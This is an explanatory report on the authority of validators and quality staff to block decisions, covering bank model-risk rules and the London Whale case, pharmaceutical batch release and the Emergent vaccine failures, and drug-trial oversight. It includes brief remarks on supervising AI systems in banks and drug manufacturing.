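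### Generative AI and the missing request for information

SR 26-2 applies to traditional statistical models and simpler forms of AI. It excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf. The agencies excluded both as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance's description of effective challenge therefore does not cover these systems, whose behaviour is the hardest to predict, and banks have to work out suitable controls for them from their own risk management practices.

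The agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Charles River Associates' *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), published on July 9, still described the request as planned. Almost eight months after the promise, no such request appears in the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), where the OCC announced the guidance itself. The list runs to December 2 and omits two numbers, but both belong to bulletins from before the end of April, too early for a request that was still planned in July. The agencies could have announced the request by another route.

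The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of November 4, introduced a framework for examining how banks use AI, which the agency now calls "super intelligence" after an executive order. In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that systems with more serious potential consequences may need tighter limits on their autonomy, more human oversight and "more independent validation". It bases this more on what a system can do than on how sophisticated it is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Judging systems by what they can do is a better way to set priorities than using the definition in SR 26-2, under which rule-based software is not a model.

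The OCC's supervisory framework gives validators no power to block deployment. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework creates no enforceable requirements and no new expectations for banks. A bank's governance "may be supported by" approval authority at important stages of a system's life, but the bank decides whether to have such stages and who holds the authority. Before deployment, a bank may also write down what the system is allowed to do and when staff should suspend it. Where people monitor a system while it runs, the framework describes them as having the authority and practical ability to intervene.

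Most banks seem unprepared to stop or report an AI model that has gone wrong, according to a Wolters Kluwer study covered in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026). Wolters Kluwer sells compliance products to banks and has an interest in finding them unprepared, which is a reason for some caution about the percentage. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that examiners have been asking about kill switches during routine examinations. By October, three of the top American regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to unnamed sources cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). These questions can prompt a bank to build a kill switch, but they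 don't determine who in the bank may use it.

### Britain, Canada and the euro area

British supervisors have kept closer to the 2011 American approach. The Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA) supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect on May 17, 2024, for banks permitted to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. The PRA expects validators to be independent, with enough standing to challenge developers and enough access to the board or its committees to raise concerns. Banks should consider restricting a model when validators find significant deficiencies. As in the United States, these are expectations about how the bank runs itself, and they do not give the validator a personal veto.

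UK supervisors also require a bank to name a senior manager who answers for the whole framework. Under the UK's accountability regime, they can take action against that manager personally. The manager can still side with the business against a validator, but doing so is riskier for them if the model later fails. SR 26-2 places no comparable duty on an American executive who overrules a validator.

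Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its revised Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect on May 1, 2027. The existing version, from 2017, applies to deposit-taking institutions such as banks. The new one extends to insurers and other federally regulated financial institutions, and explicitly includes AI and machine learning. It also separates review from approval. The reviewer assesses a model and makes recommendations, while the approver, who may be a committee, decides on its use and has the right to refuse it.

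In the euro area, the supervisor itself can block one important class of models. Banks must hold capital in proportion to the risk of their assets, and a bank that measures that risk with its own model may be able to hold less. EU law requires the bank to get permission first, and the European Central Bank (ECB) makes the decision for the largest banks. Until it has permission, a bank must use the standard method. Material changes to an approved model also need permission before the bank can make them, so a bank can't avoid review by getting one model approved and then substantially changing it.

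The ECB can attach conditions to its permission, and it can limit or revoke that permission if a bank no longer meets the requirements and is unlikely to fix the problem in time. Internal validators still do their own work, but the bank's managers, who could overrule them, cannot overrule the supervisor. American, British and Canadian supervisors also have to approve certain capital models. Supervisors want a say over these models because a bank gains directly from underestimating its risks, and other people bear part of the cost if it fails. A model that sets prices or selects customers for a marketing campaign normally needs no such permission.

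The capital requirements are binding law, while SS1/23 and E-23 set out what supervisors expect. The ECB revised its guide to internal models in July 2025 and added a section on machine learning, which American supervisors have only partly covered.

### How much influence validators have in practice

Neither American text calls for banks to publish how often their validators reject a model, approve it with conditions or are overruled, and public figures are scarce. Without more data, no one can calculate industry-wide rates of rejection and override, or tell whether the 2011 clauses on rejection changed many decisions.

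The ECB's Targeted Review of Internal Models, which finished in 2021, offers some indirect evidence of how well banks' internal validation works. Its inspectors carried out 200 investigations at 65 large banks and made more than 5,000 findings. As a result, the banks' risk-weighted assets, the total on which capital requirements depend, rose by about 12%, or €275 billion. Supervisors had already approved these models, and banks were already using them. Internal validators had either missed many of the problems or failed to get them corrected. Not every finding represents a failed validation, because some will have been minor and the inspectors were partly making banks more consistent with one another, but the increase in risk-weighted assets shows that outside scrutiny substantially changed figures that internal review had accepted.

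In *The loneliness of the model risk manager*, a 2026 opinion column in the trade magazine Risk.net, senior model-risk staff say that boards often treat their work as a cumbersome necessity, and that they would not dare to ask openly whether the board cares about it. According to the column, warnings from model-risk teams or internal audit "may be noted, but rarely trigger urgent action unless regulators step in". Some banks also press the model-risk team until a model's result looks more acceptable, when they should be questioning the business unit. The column relies on unnamed sources and gives no figures, and people who feel ignored may be more willing to talk to a journalist. It is therefore evidence that the problem exists, but it does not show that the problem is typical.

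If the account is broadly right, the 2026 changes matter more than a comparison of the two texts would suggest, because validators who get attention mainly when a regulator intervenes lose some influence when the regulator drops the sentences it used to cite. The column reports that the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, argued for scrapping SR 11-7, while model-risk managers at the same banks were alarmed.

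One of the executives quoted was more sympathetic to the boards, arguing that banks exist to earn money and no board will rank every control function above the business that pays for it. This reasonably describes how directors spend their time, but it doesn't justify waiting for a supervisor to complain before fixing a known fault in a model that determines the bank's capital or lending.

Sources told Risk.net that how seriously a bank takes its model-risk team depends heavily on its leaders' backgrounds. Practitioners often named Barclays and JPMorgan as banks that take these teams more seriously. Barclays' chief executive, C.S. Venkatakrishnan, was previously its chief risk officer and had worked in risk at JPMorgan. A former head of model risk at a large American bank said that banks that don't much believe in independent challenge tend to pick a chief risk officer from the business, someone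 who "understands us". Such an appointment can weaken every validator in the bank even if the written policy stays the same.

The column's sources suggest that validators can win more support by offering faster reviews, automated testing and simpler procedures. That may well work, but it also invites the board to judge validators by how quickly they approve models. A validator known for speed will find it harder to justify delaying a model.

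## JPMorgan's 2012 risk model: approved by its validators before the losses

On January 30, 2012, JPMorgan's internal validators, the Model Review Group, approved a new model for measuring the risk of a portfolio of credit derivatives run from London. The model cut the reported risk by about half. By the end of the year the portfolio had lost about $6.2 billion, in what became known as the London Whale affair.

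A task force of the bank's managers published its report on the losses in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* in March. The task force was investigating its own company, and JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), which announced the task force's findings to investors, acknowledged that regulators might view the facts differently. The subcommittee drew on the bank's emails and its regulators' files, and was harder on senior executives. The two reports largely agree about the model, but most of the detail about the validators' work comes from the task force.

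### Why the traders wanted a new model

The portfolio belonged to the Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested the bank's excess deposits. Henrico Dolfing (2024) explains that the CIO's credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts, were supposed to offset losses elsewhere in the bank. JPMorgan measured the portfolio's 95% value-at-risk (VaR), the amount that daily losses should exceed on only five trading days in 100. VaR does not measure how large the losses on those five days might be.

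The trader who asked for a new model thought the old one overstated the risk, and new international capital rules gave the CIO another reason to replace it. Neither reason was improper, and work started in 2011, before the portfolio broke its limit. But the trader gave the job to an analyst who reported to him and had never built a VaR model. The task force found that the analyst had asked for more support than he got.

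In mid-January 2012, the CIO exceeded its own VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit for four days in a row. According to the Senate report, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and the bank's chief risk officer agreed to raise the bank-wide limit to $140 million until January 31. Staff who requested the increase told them the new model should cut the CIO's VaR by 44%, to $57 million.

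The validators now had an informal deadline. On January 23, the trader told the analyst by email to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* reprints the message from the task force's appendix. The group approved the model a week later, one day before the higher limit expired. The task force found some evidence that the pressure had sped up the review and may have made the validators more willing to overlook operational flaws. It did not find that anyone had ordered them to approve the model.

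### What the validators tested

The Model Review Group focused on the model's method and on test results the CIO supplied. It asked for only limited back-testing (comparing a model's past estimates with the profits and losses that followed) and did not analyse the results closely enough.

The validators also never compared the new model's figures with the old one's. They considered a comparison unnecessary because they assumed that the new model, being more sophisticated, would be more accurate, which was what they were supposed to check. When the CIO switched models at the end of January, its VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. A validator should want to know which assumptions produced a fall of that size, even though the old model might have been too cautious. The comparison would have been easy, because the bank was still using the old model and senior executives already had an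 estimate of the difference.

Proper back-testing might also have exposed the problem. If the old model was right, daily gains and losses followed a normal distribution, and the new model reported half the true VaR, then losses would exceed the reported figure on about 20% of days instead of 5%. In one quarter, or about 60 trading days, that would mean about 12 breaches instead of three, which would probably be enough to reveal the error.

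Such a test still depends on honest valuations. According to the Senate report, traders began valuing their positions more favourably in late January, which hid some of the losses. The bank later cut its first-quarter pre-tax income by $660 million to correct the valuations. A validator who compared VaR with the traders' own daily results could therefore have seen fewer bad days than there were.

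### Conditions that nobody enforced

The validators noticed one serious defect. Someone had to run the model by hand, copying and pasting data between Excel spreadsheets. The Model Review Group recorded that this process was prone to error and would be hard to scale up. It approved the model anyway, with an action plan that required the CIO to automate the calculation at the same time.

The approval was conditional, but neither the validators nor the CIO's risk managers checked whether the condition had been met, and it never was. The task force concluded that the validators had no basis for thinking the CIO could meet it so quickly. The CIO's risk managers saw themselves more as users of the model than as people responsible for it. The analyst who had built the model also ran it, while still reporting to the traders whose risk it measured.

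Once the group had approved the model, the CIO's traders could keep using it unless someone intervened. Automating it would have taken money and time without further lowering their reported risk. The group could have made its approval expire on a fixed date unless a validator confirmed that the automation worked. It could also have required the CIO, until that confirmation, to report the old VaR alongside the new one and keep the higher figure within the limit.

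The model in use also differed from the one the validators thought they had approved. They assumed that the CIO was using Numerix, an approved commercial product, for one step in pricing the derivatives. In the spring they discovered that it was using West End, a program the analyst had written, so part of the approved model had bypassed their review. The CIO had also made frequent changes to formulas and code with too few controls. Treasury & Risk's *spreadsheet snags* (2013) points out that spreadsheets can pick up new errors in this way as they pass between users, so a careful review in January would not have guaranteed a sound model in March.

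### The spreadsheet error

After the losses grew in April, the Model Review Group rechecked the calculations and found a mistake in a formula for measuring changes in credit-market rates. The spreadsheet was supposed to divide the difference between the new and old rates by their average, but it divided by their sum, which is twice as large.

If a rate rose from 100 to 110, for example, the correct change would be 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would calculate 10/210, or 4.8%. VaR depends on how much prices and rates tend to move, so halving the movements makes a portfolio look safer.

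The task force thought this mistake had probably halved the measured volatility where it occurred and had lowered VaR, but could not calculate by how much. It did not know whether the mistake affected every instrument or when it had entered the spreadsheet, and changes in estimated correlations would have offset some of the effect. Reported VaR halved, but some of that fall may have come from the new method itself. If the mistake appeared after January 30, the validators could not have found it before approving the model, although automation and control over later changes might have prevented it.

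On April 13, the bank published an average first-quarter VaR of $67 million for the CIO without mentioning that it had changed the model. On May 10, Dimon said the new model was inadequate and the bank would return to the older one. The restated average was $129 million, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in Naked Capitalism's *JP Morgan Loss Bomb Confirms That It’s Time to Kill VaR* (2012).

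### What a refusal could have achieved

The CIO needed the Model Review Group's approval to use the new model, so the validators could have refused it or withheld approval until the CIO automated the calculation, compared the two models, or supplied better back-tests. They had enough information in January to justify any of these steps. The Federal Reserve had already told banks, in SR 11-7, to constrain or reject seriously deficient models.

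Refusing to approve the model would also have disrupted the bank less than refusing most bank models would. The bank could have kept measuring the portfolio's risk with the old model, which it went back to in May. The CIO would have had to reduce its positions or ask senior managers for a higher limit. Either would have inconvenienced the traders, but asking for a higher limit would have made the senior managers decide openly whether they wanted that much risk.

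The group therefore made little use of its formal authority over the model. It relied on the CIO's tests and promises, which left most of the real authority with the people who wanted the model approved, and no executive had to override a refusal.

### How much of the loss was due to the model

Traders, not the model, chose the trades. Late in 2011, senior managers told the Chief Investment Office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which would lower the bank's capital requirement. The simplest way was to sell existing positions, but the traders expected this to be expensive, so they added positions meant to offset the old ones. The portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012, too large to sell quickly without pushing prices further against the bank.

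*JP Morgan report confirms RWA reduction led to CIO loss* reported that the task force attributed the loss to this misguided plan and to management failures. JPMorgan Chase had already called the CIO's judgment, execution and escalation of problems "poor" in a presentation the previous July, *CIO Task Force Update* (2012).

Managers had many other warnings. The teaching case *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* describes traders and their managers disregarding several risk measures besides VaR. The Senate report documents more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. In the first quarter, a separate model used to calculate capital requirements estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, almost exactly what it lost, but the CIO's head of market risk thought the numbers looked like garbage.

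The old VaR model would not have predicted the size of the losses either. On April 10 alone, the portfolio lost about $400 million, six times the average VaR published for the first quarter and three times the restated figure. VaR measures losses on ordinary bad days, and no version of it was a good estimate of what a bank could lose if it had to exit an enormous position that other traders knew about.

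The new model's main effect was to stop a warning that had already reached the chief executive. The Senate subcommittee concluded that the model's lower VaR ended the limit breach and allowed the CIO to take on substantially more risk. Under the old model, the CIO's average VaR for the quarter would have been 36% above its $95 million limit, so senior executives would probably have kept seeing reports of the breach in February and March, while the portfolio was growing.

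If the validators had refused to approve the model, the bank would have had a better chance of acting before the worst losses. However, it might have raised the limit again, as it had in January, and given the hundreds of other breaches, it is hard to be confident that one more would have stopped the traders. Neither report supports an estimate of how much of the $6.2 billion loss a refusal would have prevented.

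### The regulators

The OCC, JPMorgan's main regulator for these trades, could have asked about the model in January. The Senate report found that the bank had told the agency about the VaR breach and about a new model that would sharply reduce the figure, but OCC examiners did not investigate either. The OCC had far greater formal powers than the bank's Model Review Group, yet it also accepted a result that suited the bank.

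On January 14, 2013, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued consent orders, binding agreements that required JPMorgan Chase to correct failings including weaknesses in its control of models, oversight of the trading, risk management and internal audit. The bank told investors that many of the required changes matched its own reviewers' recommendations and that it had already begun or finished some of them.

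Henrico Dolfing puts the bank's total penalties at $1.02 billion, including $300 million to the OCC. In Britain, the FCA fined the bank £137.6 million, after a 30% discount for settling early (*Final Notice*, 2013). These penalties covered the whole affair, including poor controls, misleading valuations and the bank's dealings with regulators and investors. The regulators did not set a separate penalty for approving the model, so the sums do not show how seriously they took that decision.

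### What the bank changed

The bank replaced the senior managers responsible for the CIO's losses and reclaimed as much pay as it could from those most directly involved. The board halved Dimon's pay for 2012 to $11.5 million. The changes to the board's role were more useful for validators. According to JPMorgan Chase, the board's risk committee was to receive more systematic reports on important model approvals, and the bank would need the committee's agreement to hire or fire the chief risk officer. Internal audit would add risk specialists and examine risk management more systematically.

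These measures gave the chief risk officer some protection from the chief executive but did not directly protect the validators lower down. Better reports could also help directors notice when a model had been approved but the conditions of its approval had not been met, provided the reports covered what happened after approval.

JPMorgan had used at least four VaR models for the credit derivatives since January 2012, according to an April 2013 news report reposted by Better Markets as *jpmorgan switches risk model again after whale loss*. The bank said the latest switch had an insignificant effect on average VaR for the investment bank's trading and credit portfolio.

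Even after a $6.2 billion loss, JPMorgan's validators could not always keep a model out of use by refusing to approve it. The bank's annual report for 2013 describes a Model Risk function, independent of the models' owners, that reviewed and approved models. If it refused to approve an important one, the matter had to go to senior management, and the owner had to fix the model within an agreed time and submit it again. The bank could still use the model in the meantime if the owner took steps to limit the risk, such as restricting trading. The bank could also use an important model before review, but only with permission from the head of Model Risk.

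## Medicine manufacture: the staff who must release each batch

JPMorgan's managers could keep using a model after their validators had refused it, but in the United States and the European Union nobody may sell a batch of medicine (the quantity made in one production run) until a designated person or unit has approved it. The drug company's own staff make this decision for every batch. Batch release is separate from marketing approval, in which a regulator decides whether the company may sell the medicine at all.

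### The American quality unit

The US regulation *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* (eCFR) requires every drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit with "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, containers, labels, half-finished materials and finished products. The unit also checks production records to ensure that staff have fully investigated any errors. It approves or rejects the procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality, so its authority begins before production.

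A companion rule, eCFR's *§ 211.165 Testing and release for distribution*, requires laboratory tests of each batch before release, including tests for the identity and strength of every active ingredient. The company must reject a batch that fails its specifications or "any other relevant quality control criteria". The unit can still hold back a batch that passes every test, for example because nobody has explained a broken seal. Its power to block is therefore broader than applying a preset test, but it isn't unrestricted, because the objection must concern the drug's quality.

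The right to block a batch because of its production records matters because testing uses up the product, so only a small sample can be tested. A standard sterility test of a large batch of injections takes about 20 containers. If one container in a thousand is contaminated, the chance that the sample includes a contaminated one is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or 2%. At one in a hundred, the chance is still 18%. When contamination is rare, the unit can learn more from how staff made the batch than from the test.

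The testing rule has an exception for short-lived radioactive medicines. A sterility test takes about two weeks, but technetium-99m, which hospitals use in many scans, loses half its radioactivity every six hours. A manufacturer may release these medicines before the sterility test ends, provided it completes the test as soon as possible.

In its 1978 notice introducing these rules, *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacture, Processing, Packing, or Holding*, the FDA explained that rejected material need not be destroyed. A company can reprocess it, return it to the supplier or put it to another suitable use. In response to an objection that managers could place the quality unit under the head of production, the FDA said the rules did not subordinate the unit's authority to any other department, but did not dictate a company's structure. A small company could make one person the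 whole unit. The quality unit therefore decides about each batch, but the company remains free to hire, pay and dismiss the unit's staff.

When one company makes a drug for another, the quality unit of the company that owns the product must approve it. Some commenters wanted contractors to release drugs themselves if a certificate showed that the product met its specifications. The FDA refused, because a contractor performs a service and doesn't own the goods.

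The regulations give managers no procedure for overruling a rejection. If they ship the batch anyway, the breach makes the drug "adulterated" under eCFR's general provisions on drug manufacture, even if the medicine turns out to be harmless, and the person responsible faces regulatory action. Selling an adulterated drug is also a crime. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court held that an executive who had the power to prevent such an offence can be convicted without proof of intent. John Park ran a supermarket chain that stored food in a rat-infested Baltimore warehouse, but the same statute covers medicines, so a manager who overrides a validator could also be prosecuted. Park was fined $250, and a penalty of that size would not deter many managers.

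### The European Qualified Person

EU law gives the decision to release each batch to a named individual, the Qualified Person (QP). Directive 2001/83/EC, the main EU law on medicines, requires every licensed manufacturer to have at least one QP permanently at its disposal. A QP normally needs a degree of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related subject, and two years' experience of testing medicines at a licensed manufacturer. A longer degree reduces the experience required.

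The QP certifies each batch in a register, confirming that the manufacturer made and checked the batch in line with the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation. The company must keep the register available to inspectors for at least five years.

Annex 16 of the EU's manufacturing rules requires a batch to stay at the factory, or move only under quarantine, until the Qualified Person (QP) certifies it. The annex lists 21 things the QP must ensure, including that suppliers of active ingredients are audited. The QP may delegate this work to trained colleagues or outside companies, but needs continuing assurance that they are reliable, and only the QP can sign the certificate. A QP may therefore certify tablets without visiting the factory that made their active ingredient. If the reports the QP relies on are poor, the QP has the same problem as the uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's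 model.

The annex allows a QP to certify a batch that departed unexpectedly from the approved process or test method only if the product and its ingredients still meet their registered specifications. For example, a QP could certify tablets that were mixed for ten minutes too long, but not tablets with too little active ingredient. The company must investigate the cause of the departure, correct it and assess the risk to patients. The exception does not cover planned departures, so a company cannot use it to run a cheaper process.

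No manager can certify a batch in the QP's place, so a manager who wants to sell a refused batch has to find another QP willing to sign, or replace the one who refused. The directive requires a manufacturer to tell the regulator in advance about a planned change of QP, and immediately about an unexpected one. This is weaker than protection from dismissal, but it gives an inspector a reason to ask what the previous QP had refused. The directive also lets a licence holder with the right qualifications act as the company's QP, with full authority to block a batch but no independence.

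### Whether personal liability makes a QP more independent

The directive requires member states to enforce QPs' duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and allows them to suspend a QP who faces disciplinary proceedings. National laws can add fines or criminal charges. A QP under pressure to sign can reply that signing might end their career.

Consider a QP who thinks only of the personal consequences. Refusing a batch costs K, which might be a bonus, a promotion or a job. Certifying a defective batch costs P if the regulator traces the defect to the QP's decision, which happens with probability q. If p is the probability that the batch is defective, the QP does better to refuse when:

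p > K/(qP)

If P is ten times K and q is one half, the QP will refuse only batches with more than a 20% chance of being defective, which is a poor standard for an injection. Either doubling the penalty or halving what the QP loses by refusing lowers the threshold to 10%, so protecting QPs from dismissal can be as effective as punishing them more. The register also lowers the threshold, because it shows who signed and so raises q.

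A very large penalty can make Qualified Persons (QPs) too cautious, and even a large penalty can't help a QP find a defect that the records don't show. These arguments are based on incentives. It is hard to measure how much personal liability improves QPs' decisions because every EU country uses QPs.

### The EU reform and the draft rule on AI

The European Parliament approved a reform of EU medicines law on November 25, 2026, according to Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026). The European Medicines Agency's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* gives 2026 as the expected date of entry into force, with a transition until 2028. The reform keeps the QP role. According to *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*, the new directive puts the conditions for QP qualifications in an annex but doesn't bring "a real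 relief", so it is unlikely to help much where companies struggle to recruit QPs.

The manufacturing rules may change more. Annex 22, a proposed addition on AI, went to public consultation in 2025. *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?* explains that the draft requires manufacturers to define what a model is for, set performance measures, control its training and test data, and monitor it in use. The draft also provides for human review where necessary.

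The draft excluded generative AI and large language models from critical uses because their behaviour can change or vary from one run to the next. Respondents to the consultation wanted to use these systems. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that EMA was reassessing the exclusion and had called a workshop for June 30 and July 1, 2026. EMA's inspectors aimed to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of the year, according to Scilife, a company that sells quality-management software. The revision of Chapter 1, on a manufacturer's quality system, was further behind. GMP Publishing reported in 2026 that officials were still reviewing comments on it.

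An AI model cannot be a QP under the directive, which requires a degree and work experience. It could still influence release by inspecting vials for particles, or by sorting production errors into minor and serious ones. If it classed a serious error as minor, the QP might never look at the record. Staff who reviewed only the errors the model classed as serious would miss that mistake, but they might catch it by also checking a sample of those it classed as minor.

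### Emergent's plant in Baltimore

In 2020 and 2021, Emergent BioSolutions made drug substance, a vaccine's active bulk material, for both Johnson & Johnson's and AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccines at its Bayview plant in Baltimore. The fullest account is *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. Congressional staff wrote it for two Democratic chairs who also blamed the Trump administration for hiring the company, but the report draws on internal emails and briefings by both clients and the FDA. Fierce Pharma's *Emergent destroyed up to 400M COVID-19 vaccines, far more than previously known* reports that Emergent disputed the number of doses destroyed and said it had been "open and forthcoming" with the FDA.

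Emergent's managers knew about the plant's problems before production began. In April 2020, the government agency funding the work found "inadequate quality unit oversight". In June, the FDA told Emergent that it did not consider the plant ready for commercial operations. Sean Kirk, who ran manufacturing, wrote to a colleague that it was "a huge understatement" to say the quality group had room to improve, and that he had been warning senior executives for a few years. In July, Emergent signed contracts worth $482 million with Johnson & Johnson and $174 million with AstraZeneca. It started AstraZeneca's first commercial batches late that month, before it had fixed all the deficiencies.

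In a September warning, the plant's senior director of quality admitted that the plant was not yet in full compliance, "BUT—we are making [vaccine] batches NOW", according to Fierce Pharma. In November, an outside consultant told the company "very loudly" that some of its work broke the manufacturing rules.

Quality staff had the authority to keep a bad batch from leaving the plant, and Emergent and its clients discarded many. In October and November 2020, Emergent aborted or rejected seven AstraZeneca batches because of microbial contamination. By April 2021, it had lost a third of the commercial batches it had started for AstraZeneca. But the warnings concerned whether the plant should be running at all, and staff can refuse to release a batch only after it has been made. A quality unit can also reject production procedures, which might have delayed the start. The House Select Subcommittee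 describes warnings and discarded batches, but no attempt by quality staff to stop production from starting.

Managers had a reasonable argument for starting early. Emergent's *Initial Response to the Form FDA 483* (2021), its reply to an FDA inspection, says the company went straight to full-scale production because of the critical need for vaccine. A successful batch would save months, and if later checks worked, a failed one would waste money and materials without hurting anyone. But Emergent did not bear the whole cost of failed batches. AstraZeneca paid it more than $21 million for 18 aborted or rejected batches, and the government was paying it to reserve capacity.

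Johnson & Johnson could have refused as well. In November 2020, its director of pharmaceutical regulatory compliance raised concerns about Emergent's limited experience, but senior executives agreed to "move forward".

In February 2021, material from AstraZeneca's vaccine contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Johnson & Johnson detected the problem in March. The FDA inspected the plant from April 12 to 20 and listed nine failings in its report, which the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published. Security footage showed employees dragging unsealed bags of waste past materials for the other vaccine. On 19 days, one worker entered both production areas, but recorded a shower only once.

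None of the nine findings was that the quality unit lacked authority. But Emergent had released another batch on March 10 without properly investigating a leak during filling or a torn bag in the freezer. Making sure such errors are investigated is central to a quality unit's job. The Bayview unit seems to have lacked skill, information and stability more than formal power. The senior director of quality changed twice between August 2020 and April 2021, and the company-wide head of quality twice in the year from November 2020.

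The clearest evidence of weak independence is from February 11, 2021, when employees removed yellow "hold tags" from two containers of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant. Quality staff used these tags to mark material with a possible defect. Employees put the tags back that evening. A consultant concluded in an email that the purpose was "to avoid drawing attention" to the containers. The senior director of quality and the quality assurance manager were among those who knew. Removing the tags did not release the vaccine, because the hold remained in force, but people whose job was to block bad batches had gone along with hiding a doubtful one from the regulator.

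Emergent stressed in its reply to the FDA that its new head of quality, Mary Oates, reported directly to the chief executive. Oates had joined in November 2020, three months before the cross-contamination, and in December had expressed surprise that the company had not fixed earlier contamination. Her access to the chief executive did not get the plant cleaned up in time. The company also promised that outside experts would certify every batch.

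The FDA allowed Emergent to resume production for Johnson & Johnson in the summer, despite five remaining concerns. Emergent made 15 more batches between August 2021 and February 2022. None of them was usable, according to an August 2022 update from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022).

| Outcome | Doses (millions) |
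|---|---|
| Destruction of doses from before the April 2021 pause | 240 |
| Expiry of AstraZeneca doses in quarantine | 60 |
| Loss of six batches after production resumed | 90 |
| Loss of the other nine batches | 135 |
| **Total lost** | **525** |
| Release after FDA review | 180 |

About a quarter of the 705 million doses were therefore fit for use and released in time. Medical Xpress (2022), citing The New York Times, reported that no contaminated doses reached the public. The checks before release protected the people who received the vaccine but did much less for those still waiting for one, because the plant had already used the materials and time by the time each batch was refused. The 60 million doses that expired while awaiting a decision also show a drawback of barring release until someone approves it.

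### Quality units without enough authority

The FDA has found quality units that lacked the power the rules require. An inspection report reproduced by FDAnews describes a company whose written procedures left out the unit's authority to approve and reject batches. Someone outside the unit approved the manufacturing and quality records for a batch of lidocaine cream, a local anaesthetic, and then released the batch, checking their own earlier approval. The quality unit had no part in the release.

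*Frequent GMP Violations in pharmaceutical Companies (1)*, an undated review of two years of FDA warning letters, found that some companies sold medicines without testing whether they met their final specifications. In many cases they had not tested for microbes either.

For years, FDA inspectors have cited the clause on the quality unit's written procedures more often than almost any other drug-manufacturing rule. In June 2021 they cited Emergent under similar wording for not fully following the unit's responsibilities. But the citation covers anything from an incomplete manual to a unit that managers ignore, so counting these citations would overstate how often a unit lacked authority.

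### When there is a shortage

A shortage increases the harm from refusing a batch, the D in the blocking rule, and sometimes justifies accepting a defect. American law requires FDA staff to consult the agency's shortage specialists before taking enforcement action that could seriously disrupt the supply of an important drug. The agency can then choose not to enforce a rule for a particular product. For example, it has let companies ship injections containing stray particles along with filters to remove them and a letter warning hospitals. Before agreeing, it wants evidence that the filter works, and it may also require extra tests or an outside expert to check each batch. These are conditional approvals by the regulator, and a company that decided on its own that a shortage excused a defect would still be breaking the law.

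In a public health emergency, the FDA can formally waive manufacturing rules for a product it has authorised for emergency use. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine had such an authorisation. In June 2021, the FDA cleared the first batches from Emergent's Bayview plant after reviewing plant records and test results, but declined to authorise the plant. For doses sent abroad, the companies had to let the FDA tell foreign regulators how Emergent had made them.

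Annex 16 contains no shortage exception, and a QP cannot certify a batch that fails its specification, even if patients need it. The directive lets a national authority temporarily allow distribution of an unauthorised medicine in response to an epidemic or a chemical or nuclear threat. If the authority recommends or requires the medicine's use, member states must protect manufacturers and health professionals from civil and administrative liability for the consequences, though the ordinary law on defective products still applies. Much of the responsibility therefore passes to the authority that made the exception.

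A separate rule covers treatments made from living cells, where a failed batch may be the only one a patient can have. The manufacturer may supply a failed batch if the patient would otherwise face an immediate and serious danger and the treating doctor asks for it. The manufacturer must tell the doctor that the product failed its specification, explain the risks and record the doctor's acceptance. The override comes from the doctor, who knows how ill the patient is and has no stake in the sale.

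The EU's 2026 reform tackles medicine shortages mainly from the supply side. Member states will be able to require companies to supply enough medicine to meet patients' needs, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026). That could put more pressure on the Qualified Person to release a doubtful batch, because a refusal might leave the company unable to deliver the required amount.

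## Drug trials and approvals: ethics boards, clinical holds and overruled reviewers

A Qualified Person decides whether each batch of an authorised medicine may leave the factory. Long before that, a new drug must be tested in human trials and approved for marketing. In the United States, three bodies hold four powers over it. In the table, "sponsor" means the company or institute responsible for the trial.

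| Power | Who can go ahead despite a refusal | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics board refuses or suspends a trial | Nobody at the institution | A new trial waits |
| Data monitoring committee advises stopping a trial | The sponsor | The trial continues |
| FDA orders a clinical hold on a trial | Nobody, until the FDA lifts the hold | A new trial may start after 30 days |
| FDA refuses marketing approval | Nobody outside the FDA, but its senior officials can overrule the reviewers | The drug stays off the market |

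### Ethics boards

American rules call an ethics board an institutional review board. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Institutional Review Boards* (1981) gives it authority to approve a trial, demand changes or refuse. Officials of the hospital or university may stop a trial the board has approved but may not approve one it has refused. The board can also suspend a trial that breaks its requirements or causes unexpected serious harm.

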